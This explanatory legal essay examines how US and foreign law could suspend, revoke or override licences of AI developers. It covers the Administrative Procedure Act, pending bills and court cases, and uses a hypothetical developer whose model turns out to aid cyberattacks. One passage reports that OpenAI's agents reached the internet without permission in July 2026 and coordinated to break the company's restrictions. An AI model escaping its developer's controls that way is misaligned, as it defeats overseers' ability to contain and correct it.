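# Suspending an AI Developer's Licence for Public-Interest Harm, and the Legal Basis for Emergency Overrides

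## What does it mean to suspend or override a licence?

Governments control many dangerous activities by licence. An airline, a bank or a drug maker may operate only with official permission, and the authority that grants the permission can usually withdraw it. A newer question is whether a government may stop a company from building or offering an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of the harm it might cause. A regulator may suspend a licence for public-interest harm, even where the holder has broken no rule, if the statute that creates the licence gives it that power. As of December 2026, however, the United States has no general licence to develop AI, so federal regulators have no such licence to suspend.

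American agencies cannot give themselves the missing power. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general law on how agencies act, allows one to impose a sanction only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it and only "as authorized by law" (section 558, National Archives text). Section 551 defines "sanction" to include fines, seizures, the suspension of a licence, any prohibition, and a new requirement to hold a licence. So as a rule an agency needs legal authority to suspend a developer's licence, order an unlicensed developer to stop, or introduce a licence requirement.

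The president has not created an AI licence by decree either. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models, but the disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing or new statute. Several bills would create powers to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law, according to Tam's November 2026 summary, *United States*.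 One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Some commentators think this picture is too formal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme a de facto licensing regime in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same case in August. The Center's main evidence is that OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework as of October. These writers are probably right about how companies now behave. But a company that released a model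 without the government's approval would break no licensing law, and a company whose permission has no public terms has little to rely on when the government withdraws it.

### Suspension and its neighbours

A licence is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful, even if the statute calls it a permit, certificate, charter or approval. Registration can be a borderline case. For example, New York requires large developers of frontier models to register by 1 January 2027. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which New York's law identifies as those trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations.) The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists the developers' duties as disclosures, safety frameworks and incident reports, and does not include getting approval for a model.

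"Suspend", "revoke" and "recall" differ in what a company loses and whether the company can get it back, though people often use the words interchangeably.

| Measure | What the authority does | What the company may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Withdraws the licence for a time | Resume if the licence comes back |
| Revocation | Withdraws the licence permanently | Nothing under that licence |
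| Refusal to renew | Declines to grant a further term | Carry on until the old term ends |
| Product recall | Makes the company take back a product already in use | Sell its other products |
| Fine | Takes money | Carry on, with its licence intact |

Refusing to renew a licence is among the slowest ways to end a dangerous activity, though it looks like the gentlest. If the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, section 558 keeps the old licence in force until the agency decides. Long licence terms add to the delay. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal for federal AI charters under which companies would seek reapproval every ten years. If non-renewal were the only remedy, a danger discovered in year two could continue for another eight years.

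A recall applies to a product and doesn't affect the company's permission to do business. The difference from a suspension is clear with cars, but if an AI model runs on the developer's own servers, customers could not tell the two apart, because either one cuts off the service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then objected to "recalling a commercial model", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. In law, the directive was a new licence requirement on foreign access rather than a recall or a suspension, and the department lifted it on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

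Fines change a company's incentives but leave its model running. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes heavy fines as a strong incentive to comply and would reserve denial of market access for particularly egregious cases of non-compliance and harm. Reserving it for the worst cases makes sense for punishing misconduct, but less sense when nobody has misbehaved and the regulator's only concern is that the model is dangerous now.

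### Breach and harm

Suppose an inspector finds raw chicken in a fridge that is far too warm, and the health authority suspends the restaurant's permit until the owner repairs the fridge. The ground for suspension is breach-based, because the owner broke a hygiene rule. Now suppose the kitchen is spotless but the town's tap water carries a dangerous germ, and the authority suspends the permit of every restaurant on the affected streets. This ground is harm-based. It depends only on the danger, so the authority can suspend a permit even if the owner has a good record.

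Suspensions on the two grounds also end differently. The owner with the warm fridge can get the permit back by fixing the fridge, but the owner with the bad water may have nothing to fix and would then have to wait until the danger passes or somebody else removes it.

Section 558 is better suited to a licence holder who has broken a rule than to one who complies but still causes harm. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must ordinarily give the holder written notice of the "facts or conduct" behind the action and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". That opportunity is of little use to a holder who already complies. There is an exception for wilful violations and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The exception excuses the agency from this procedural step but does not create a general power to suspend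 in the public interest. The ground for suspension must come from the statute governing the particular licence.

Drafters can narrow the gap between breach-based and harm-based grounds by writing licence conditions that require developers to respond to dangers. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. If a licence contained that condition, a developer who learned of a danger and did nothing would be in breach, and the regulator could act without a harm-based ground. The regulator would still need a harm-based ground for dangers that no condition covers, and for dangers that the developer is working in good faith to remove but cannot yet.

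### Overrides in two directions

A regulator suspends a licence by withdrawing the permission it gave, following the procedure in the licensing statute. An emergency override comes from outside that procedure. For example, if a mayor orders every restaurant in town to close during a flood, the restaurants must close even though their permits remain valid. Once the order ends, they can reopen without asking the health authority.

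An override can also allow something that would normally need a licence. For example, a medicines regulator may let doctors give a vaccine during an epidemic before ordinary approval is complete. Governments may want something similar for AI, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them as well as exploit them. In a letter of 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the Commerce Secretary exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that the government had approved the model's deployment to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This is a weak example of an override because the department was only relaxing a requirement it had imposed two weeks earlier. A stronger override would let a company run a model without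 a licence that Congress had required, and an official would need a statute with an emergency exception to grant it.

An order against a company that neither holds nor needs a licence is a prohibition on an otherwise lawful activity, since there is no licence to suspend or override. Such powers are ordinary outside AI. Anderljung and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar people from serving as directors of publicly traded companies even though directors need no licence. American AI developers hold no general licence, so any order that stops one of them today must either be of this kind or restrict a particular product or transaction.

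### Where a licence could attach

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that lawmakers could require a licence at any of three stages in making a frontier model: acquiring computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres used for training, and its partner OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The effect of a suspension would depend on which of these licences was suspended.

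**Computing hardware.** Suspending a data centre's licence would stop training runs inside it, but would not shut down a finished model running elsewhere. Many AI companies rent their computing power, so the licence holder is often not the developer, and the suspension could also halt the work of tenants whose models raise no concern. The United States already licenses one part of this stage, the export of advanced chips. Records that a congressional committee chair released in November 2026 showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau and colleagues report, and none of those chips had shipped as of May. Suspending an export licence before the chips ship would stop the sale, but suspending it after delivery would not affect them. In neither case would the suspension affect data centres in the United States.

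Suspending a training licence would stop work on a model before it was finished. The developer would still have the partly trained version and could resume training if the licence were restored. Someone could steal that version in the meantime, so the regulator would have to keep the licence's security conditions in force during the suspension. Anderljung and colleagues compare a training licence to the special certificate that the United States requires for test flights of experimental aircraft, which can crash just as other flights can.

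**Deployment.** Licensing at deployment most resembles familiar licensing, such as the approval a drug needs before sale. Suspending the licence would end public access to the model if it runs on servers the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), other people have copies that the suspension cannot recall. The developer would also remain free to train a successor and, unless the statute defined deployment broadly, to keep using the model inside the company. Internal use could be a large gap. Developers often use a model internally and have paid testers try it before they release it widely, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, and they may never intend to release some models.

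Smith also considers a single licence that a developer would obtain before starting and have to maintain throughout. Suspending it would stop everything at once, which makes it the most powerful instrument and probably the hardest to use in proportion to the danger. The reach of a suspension also depends on whether the law licenses the activity or the company. If it licenses the activity, a regulator can stop one model and leave the rest of the business alone, whereas suspending a company's licence stops every model it offers.

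### An imaginary developer

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law and a company called Ardley holds a valid deployment licence for one frontier model. Ardley tested the model before release, as its licence required. It keeps the weights secure on rented servers, monitors how customers use the model and files its reports on time. Some months after release, outside researchers try a new way of questioning the model and find that it gives serious help with a cyberattack by locating unknown flaws in widely used software and writing working code to exploit them. Ardley reports the result to the regulator the same day and starts work on a fix, which may take weeks. Nobody has yet used the model in an attack, and no condition of the licence forbids this ability.

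The story is plausible. Smith thought many models would probably show new capabilities and vulnerabilities even after careful evaluation, because the science of testing them was at an early stage.

A fine would be unsuitable because there was no misconduct to punish. Refusing to renew the licence would come too late, and revoking it seems excessive if the fix works. Suspending the data centre's licence would disrupt the wrong company and all its other tenants. A short suspension of Ardley's own licence is the obvious measure, but since there has been no breach, the regulator can order it only if Congress wrote a harm-based ground into the law. Without that ground, the government would have to look for an emergency override in another statute. It might also want to use a permissive override, so that the firms repairing the software could keep using the model that found the flaws.

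## Does anyone license AI developers, and how could such a licence be taken away?

Ardley's deployment licence has no counterpart in American law. As of December 2026, the closest equivalent is probably New York's registration of large frontier developers under the RAISE Act, but a registration gives a regulator much less to take away than a licence would.

An official can refuse a developer a licence but not a registration. New York can act against a registered developer that neglects its duties, but it has granted no approval that it could suspend. New York legislators have also considered a licence. The *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), a bill that Assembly member Vanel and colleagues introduced in January 2025, would give the state's Department of State "discretion to issue or refuse to issue any license" under it.

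A heavy penalty can make a duty to disclose look like a licence. Suppose a law bars a company from operating until it files a disclosure statement, and fines it for each day it breaks that rule. If officials must accept any complete statement, they cannot keep the company out of the market once it files. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to this design. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The text on congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with the developer's duties under the bill, and sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. A developer that complied fully could apparently still deploy a system with alarming test results. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since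 the Senate's Commerce Committee received the bill on 29 September 2025.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, also relies on disclosure. It would apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. They would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, pay for an outside audit every year and disclose more after substantially modifying a model. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its own risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally, so the developer makes the decision that a licensing authority would otherwise make.

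The bill grew out of a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describe the draft's sanctions as civil penalties and injunctions for developers that fail to comply. An injunction can stop a company, but it comes from a court, and here it would follow a breach. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a separate power that does not depend on a licence either. The wider package could also undo the state registration. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

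### A licence for the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors of AI developers rather than the developers themselves. Private "independent verification organizations" would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license each organisation after finding that it was independent of the industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers.

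The bill lists findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke an auditor's licence. Several involve a fault or change in the auditor, such as submitting a misleading plan, departing from the plan in a way that matters, or losing its independence. The auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

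The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence on finding that "evolution of technology" has made the auditor's methods obsolete. This ground requires no fault and is close to a harm-based one. An auditor that followed its approved plan exactly could lose its licence because the models had changed.

Suppose Ardley were large enough to need one of these auditors, and the auditor's methods could not have detected the new way of questioning the model. The Under Secretary might have to revoke the auditor's licence, but Ardley would have no licence to revoke, and the auditor's loss of its licence would not in itself take the dangerous model offline.

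### Who has proposed licensing the developers?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away and enforce safety standards. That September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence conditions would have included testing before release and incident reporting, but the framework left open how the body would suspend a licence. The senators' 2025 legislation proposed the testing programme instead of licensing.

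Four more recent proposals would create a licence, but only the New York bill uses that word for a permission that a state agency could start issuing under the text as written. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, outlines a federal system with three kinds of licence. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also pushing that bill.

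| Proposal | Who would grant permission | What would need permission |
|---|---|---|
| New York licensing bill | The state's Department of State | High-risk AI systems, including many in health care, transport, finance and targeted advertising |
| ControlAI's framework | A US AI Security Institute, independent of the Commerce Department | Training runs above 10²⁵ operations; data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second; applications that use a licensed model |
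| National AI Charter Act framework | Congress, for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new charter authority, for smaller ones | Operating as an AI company, with a separate approval for each high-risk system |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | Developing or distributing certain advanced models, with a separate approval before deployment |

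The New York bill has the fullest provisions on suspension. The department could suspend, cancel or revoke a licence "for a violation" of the law or its regulations, normally after giving the holder notice and a chance to be heard. It could also order a "summary suspension", which takes effect before the case is decided, if "public health, safety, or welfare imperatively requires emergency action". The department would have to include that finding in its order, but it would not have to find a violation.

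So New York could suspend Ardley's licence the day after Ardley reported the danger, but the suspension might not last. It would hold only while the department pursued "revocation or other action", which the department would have to begin and decide promptly, and the bill's general power to revoke requires a violation. The department could probably fill this gap by adding the harm-based ground that the legislature left out, because the bill lets it create additional causes for suspension by regulation.

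The bill also allows stop orders and seizures, which would apply to the system itself and not just the licence. If a system's code is public, the platform that hosts it becomes the "operator" and has the legal duties. The state can then act against the platform, though this doesn't address copies that people have already downloaded. An earlier version of the bill got no further than an Assembly committee, according to the New York State Senate's page on *Assembly Bill A8195*, and the 2025 version went to the Assembly's science and technology committee when it was introduced.

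**ControlAI** would require developers seeking a training licence to plan for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risks. Data centres would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The hardware threshold is low compared with the training threshold. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need more than three years at full speed for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so many facilities could need a licence without being able to train a covered model in any practical time. The advantage of the low hardware threshold is that the regulator would see smaller facilities that a developer might try to combine.

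ControlAI's proposal details how to get a licence but does not cover suspending or revoking one. It would let an expert AI Security Board order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. That power is based on harm, since "dangerous" does not require a breach, but it applies to the product rather than the licence. As far as the proposal goes, a developer whose model the board shut down would still hold its training licence and could start on a successor. The proposal also does not specify whether the developer would get a hearing or what it would have to show to restart the model.

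**The national charter.** Jayapal's framework covers much more than safety. Broadband Breakfast reports that chartered companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and would have to put union and public-interest representatives on their boards. Its article *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026) reports that Jayapal told an interviewer Amazon Web Services would have to divest one side of its business. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear how many businesses would need a charter.

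Under this plan, federal safety inspectors could order a company to stop a system using an emergency shutdown capability that every chartered company would have to maintain. Common Dreams reports in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that the government could also revoke the charter of a company that committed particularly egregious acts, which would be a breach-based ground. Neither outlet reports a temporary suspension of the charter, or a test that inspectors would have to meet before ordering a shutdown.

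The charter's condition that companies have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm could matter more than either power. The duty is so broad that some harms would themselves be breaches, and a regulator could then act against a company that had followed every specific safety rule. Whether Ardley would be in breach is unclear, because it identified the risk and is trying to prevent the harm. It has complied if the duty is to make reasonable efforts, but if the duty is to succeed, it might be in breach as soon as somebody used the model in an attack.

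**The superintelligence ban.** The Sanders–Casar bill would first require developers to pause advanced AI development, which needs no licence today, until a new regulator had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. In law, this would be a prohibition rather than an industry-wide suspension, because it would apply even to companies that had broken no rule, and a company could not end it by improving its own conduct.

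Afterwards the bill would work more like a licensing law. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a department that could authorise companies to develop advanced models, approve each model before deployment, and order potentially dangerous systems to be removed from the internet, modified or disabled. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation. This appears to be a penalty, whereas the orders against systems appear to be based on harm. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), does not mention temporary suspension.

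The summary does include "the corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good. That charter makes the company a legal entity, unlike Jayapal's kind of AI charter. A company that lost only an AI licence could still do other work, but a dissolved company could not.

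A permanent ban on superintelligence would override the licensing system, and no authorisation could lift it. Its reach depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The one-page summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' release at introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. A model that only matches human performance at many tasks could therefore be banned outright under the summary's definition but fall under the licensing rules if the release's definition applies.

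None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The November elections improved its chances, since Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and hold 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. But pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Wilkins notes that it is also unclear whether moderate Democrats will back the ban. Disclosure and third-party audits have better prospects. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both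 the large developers and safety advocates already support them.

### Is licensing a good idea?

Supporters want the government to have control before any harm occurs. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework by comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which must all meet public conditions before they can open. Fines and lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, whereas a licence requires the developer to produce its evidence first and keeps the model off the market if that evidence is poor.

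Sanders' office cites the events of July 2026 as a reason to act. OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet without permission and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence for licensing deployment, because MeriTalk reports that the models were still being tested. A licence to release a model to the public would not have covered them, though a licence to develop one might have, if its conditions included secure testing and somebody checked that the company met them.

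The comparison with drugs is also limited because a drug regulator approves a product for particular conditions and can assess its safety for those uses, while a general-purpose model has no such list. ControlAI tries to address this with its application licence, which would require developers to declare the purpose and sector of each product they build on a licensed model. That would help with a medical chatbot, but not much with a general assistant that answers whatever its users ask.

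Supporters also argue that a licence gives the government continuing leverage over the developer. A rich company can pay a daily fine and keep operating, but it cannot lawfully operate without a licence, so it has a reason to keep cooperating after its model has passed the first review.

Some of this is true of any power to stop a company, with or without a licence. ControlAI's board would act by direct order against a dangerous model, and a legislature could give a board the same power over unlicensed developers. A licence mainly adds information and shifts the burden of proof. The regulator would know in advance who was training what and on which machines, and the developer would have to show that its model was acceptable, whereas an official who wants to stop an unlicensed company normally has to justify the order. Both would help in an emergency, when the government may have little time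 to find the right data centre or build a case. They are probably a better argument for licensing than the power to stop a model, which Congress could create more simply.

Opponents worry that licensing would protect companies that are already large. A big developer can afford lawyers and months of testing, and it may welcome rules that a newcomer cannot meet. One of the first prominent calls for a licence came from the head of OpenAI, which added to this worry.

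The usual reply to the objection that licensing would burden small companies is to license only the largest developers, and the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act show how that might work. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can presumably pay for an audit. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which protects small companies but would leave the regulator unable to respond if an inexpensively trained model turned out to be dangerous. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead let its secretary define "advanced" AI and move the threshold as the technology changed, according to Wilkins. A threshold that can be lowered is safer for the public but worse for newcomers, who could start a model that needs no licence and find that it needs one by the time they finish. The objection is strongest against the New York bill, which counts credit scoring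 and psychological profiling for advertising as high-risk systems and so would require licences from many firms that are nowhere near the frontier.

Critics also point out that the tests are weak. If evaluators cannot reliably find out what a model can do, a licence may certify a dangerous model as safe, and the public may trust the model too much. This is a serious problem for approval before release, but it is also the best reason to let a regulator suspend a licence afterwards, since a decision based on poor evidence should be open to change when better evidence arrives. Ardley's model passed its tests and then turned out to be dangerous, and a law with only an entry test would have given the regulator no way to respond.

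When the regulator suspended a licence, it would often be relying on the same weak evidence. It could shut down a useful model by mistake or fail to stop a dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this through its rules for auditors, who would have to explain how their methods would keep up with the technology and would lose their licences if the methods fell behind. This would push auditors to improve their tests, but there is not yet a science of testing for them to draw on.

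The last common complaint is that government agencies are slow. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the first rules on safety frameworks and auditors, even though there is no developer licence to design. Delay would be more serious under the Sanders–Casar bill, because the pause lasts until the new regulator is ready. If the regulator took two years to hire its scientists and agree on its rules, advanced development would stop for two years, including work on models that might turn out to be harmless.

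ControlAI's proposal would speed up licensing by automatically approving any application that closely resembled one the regulator had already licensed and added no significant capabilities. However, a small change could matter more than the regulator expects. An agency can suspend licences faster than it grants them. New York's bill, for example, would let officials take their time over an application but act within a day in an emergency. Under Jayapal's framework, revocation could be slow for companies worth $1 billion or more. Congress itself would grant their charters, and might also have to vote to revoke one unless the eventual bill gave that job to somebody else.

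## Can a licence be suspended when its holder has broken no rule?

A licence can be suspended when its holder has broken no rule if the law under which it was issued allows this. Courts in the United States and Europe have upheld decisions to take permits away from businesses that had complied with the rules, usually without compensation. But the official needs a legal basis other than a general concern for the public interest.

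In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence so broadly that it hardly matters what a permission is called. In the National Archives text, section 551(8) covers any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". A federal AI charter of the kind Representative Jayapal proposes would be a licence, and so would a federal register of developers, even if officials had to accept every complete form. New York's register falls outside the definition because the Act governs only federal agencies. The broad definition mostly helps licence holders, who can all claim the protections of section 558, and gives agencies no extra power to suspend.

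### Why the public-interest exception is not a power

The US Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Act explains what section 558(b) means by "authorized by law" in its chapter *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*. An early draft had required authority from a "statute", and the drafters changed the word to "law" so that agencies could also rely on treaties, court decisions and recognised administrative practice. The authority can be general or specific, and can be implied. So a holder can't win just by showing that the licensing statute doesn't use the word "suspend".

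The public-interest exception in section 558(c) lets an agency skip the usual notice and chance to comply, but its wording indicates that it doesn't itself authorise the agency to suspend a licence. Subsection (a), in the United States Code's *Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses* (2017), applies the section "to the exercise of a power or authority", so the agency must already have one. Subsection (c) adds a condition to that power and lifts the condition in urgent cases. If the exception were itself a power, officials could suspend every federal licence on public-interest grounds, and the requirement of legal authority in 558(b) would mean very little.

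The Attorney General's example is also an early case of suspension without a proven breach. After an air accident, the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics could suspend the pilot's licence during the investigation, before anyone knew whether the pilot had done anything wrong. The manual cites a separate aviation statute for this suspension, and uses the exception only to explain why the pilot need not get "another chance" first.

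The protection in 558(c) has gaps that a drafter could use. It covers the withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment of a licence, but the Act's definition of "licensing" also includes limiting, modifying and conditioning one. On the face of the text, an agency with power to amend Ardley's licence could add a condition without first offering a chance to comply. According to the manual, temporary licences also get no such protection, so Congress could keep more control over new models by starting each one on a short temporary licence.

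### A power that judges found between the lines

The most useful American case is *Gun South, Inc. v. Brady* (1989), decided by the 11th Circuit, a federal appeals court. Gun South, a licensed wholesaler, had permits to import 4,700 semi-automatic rifles of one model. The law required the government to admit guns "generally recognized" as suitable for sport, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had approved this model before. In March 1989 the government suspended imports of assault-type rifles for 90 days while it reconsidered whether they were suitable. Customs officers then stopped a Gun South shipment at the airport in Birmingham, Alabama. The company had broken no rule. The government had suspended only the permits for one kind of product, so Gun South kept its dealer's licence.

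Neither the statute nor the regulations mentioned suspending these permits, but the judges ruled two to one that the Bureau could do so. They reasoned that because Congress had banned most gun imports and allowed only narrow exceptions, the Bureau had to be able to pause permits it might have granted by mistake. Otherwise, dealers could import large numbers of banned rifles before the Bureau finished checking.

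This power is narrower than suspension for harm. The Bureau's ground was that the rifles might fail the statute's entry test. Harm mattered only because the judges thought that a gun's general recognition as a sporting gun could change with how people used it, even if the gun stayed the same. The Bureau had evidence that use had changed, including several murders and a 57 per cent rise in traces of assault-type rifles from crime scenes.

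Ardley's model hasn't changed since its release either, though researchers have learned more about it. If a statute allowed licences only for models that are safe to deploy, a regulator could cite *Gun South* to justify a pause while it checked whether the model still qualified. That argument would fail if the statute required only that the developer complete certain evaluations before getting a licence, because Ardley completed them.

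The entry test can also support a permanent withdrawal. In July 1989, after a three-month study, ATF (1989) announced that it would make the suspension permanent for many of the rifles. In 1998 the Treasury decided that certain modified rifles did not meet the sporting test, and ATF revoked import permits held by another company, Springfield. Springfield sued and lost in the trial court, according to the appeal judgment on FindLaw.

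*Gun South* is a weak precedent for an AI regulator, though. The judges deferred several times to the Bureau's reading of its own statute, and the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024) (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute allows, although an agency's view can still persuade them if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Mark and Scher also expect courts to demand clear authority from Congress for anything as consequential as AI licensing, which would make an implied power harder to find.

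The court's treatment of section 558 is weak too. The judges rejected the complaint about lack of notice because the Bureau had not revoked anything, yet the United States Code lists suspension alongside revocation. They could have reached the same result by applying the public-safety exception.

The dissenting judge, Walter Hoffman, thought that the Bureau had exceeded its authority, since Congress had said that the government "shall" admit sporting guns and everyone agreed that the Bureau had approved these permits properly. He also noted that each permit lasted six months. One had already expired and the other would expire in August, so a temporary suspension could have nearly the same effect as a revocation. Ardley would face a similar problem if competitors released better models while its own was offline.

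### Writing harm into the licence

A legislature can avoid most of this argument by listing harm as a ground. The Swedish alcohol law in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989) required the authority to revoke or restrict a licence if the sale of alcohol caused drunkenness or disturbed the peace, *or* if the holder broke the law or the licence conditions. A restaurant owner who obeyed every rule could therefore lose the licence because of rowdy customers. The authority could instead issue a warning or special instructions if these would probably solve the problem.

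British gambling law allows suspension on suspicion alone. The Gambling Commission's *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* explains that the regulator may suspend a licence when it opens a review, or during one, if it suspects that the holder is running the activity in a way "inconsistent with the licensing objectives", which include protecting children and vulnerable people. Breach of a licence condition is a separate ground. But the Commission says it suspends only when nothing else will deal with the "alleged breaches", so its officials seem to look for fault even where the statute doesn't require it.

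**A bare public-interest test.** Congress could let a regulator suspend a licence "in the public interest". That would cover Ardley, but it might also cover a developer whose products put people out of work or whose chief executive had annoyed the government. No developer could be sure in advance what would trigger a suspension.

Courts could still review such a suspension. American judges can set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the statute, violates the Constitution or is arbitrary, but they don't ask whether they would have made the same choice. In *Gun South*, the judges began by presuming the suspension valid but still checked that the Bureau had evidence. Judges can also look at an official's purpose. In *Tre Traktörer*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the company's claim that officials were using the alcohol law to collect taxes, and found nothing in the facts to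 support it.

Review of this kind catches decisions made without evidence or for an improper purpose, but is much less likely to catch one that is merely unwise. A test such as "serious risk to life or to critical infrastructure" would still cover Ardley, and it would give a judge a definite standard to compare the evidence with.

### Is a licence property?

A holder may argue that its licence is valuable property that the government cannot simply take away. In American constitutional law, that argument depends on whether the holder has an "entitlement" to the licence. Mark and Scher illustrate this with *Board of Regents v. Roth*, in which a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no interest in the job after the year ended, so the university did not owe him a hearing or reasons. By the same logic, Ardley has a fairly strong claim to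 keep its licence for the current term but a weak claim to have it renewed. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state when a developer's entitlement begins, because a company may spend heavily before it has trained anything.

The strength of the entitlement also depends on the grounds for ending it. In *Tre Traktörer*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the company could arguably claim a right to keep trading unless it broke its conditions or gave rise to another statutory ground for revocation. A developer can make that claim with confidence if the statute allows suspension only for breach, but its right is weaker from the start if the statute also allows suspension for danger.

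In either case, an entitlement in American law mainly gives the licence holder a right to a fair procedure. It doesn't guarantee that the holder will keep the licence or be compensated for losing it.

### Who pays?

A suspension for harm makes a blameless company lose money for everyone else's safety, so there is a good moral case for compensation, but the legal case is weaker. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and Gun South argued that the suspension was a taking. The 11th Circuit held that the company had to bring that claim in the Claims Court, which hears claims for money against the federal government. The court added that it saw no taking anyway, because the government was regulating and made no profit, the suspension was temporary, and the company had not shown that its rifles would lose an unreasonable amount of value.

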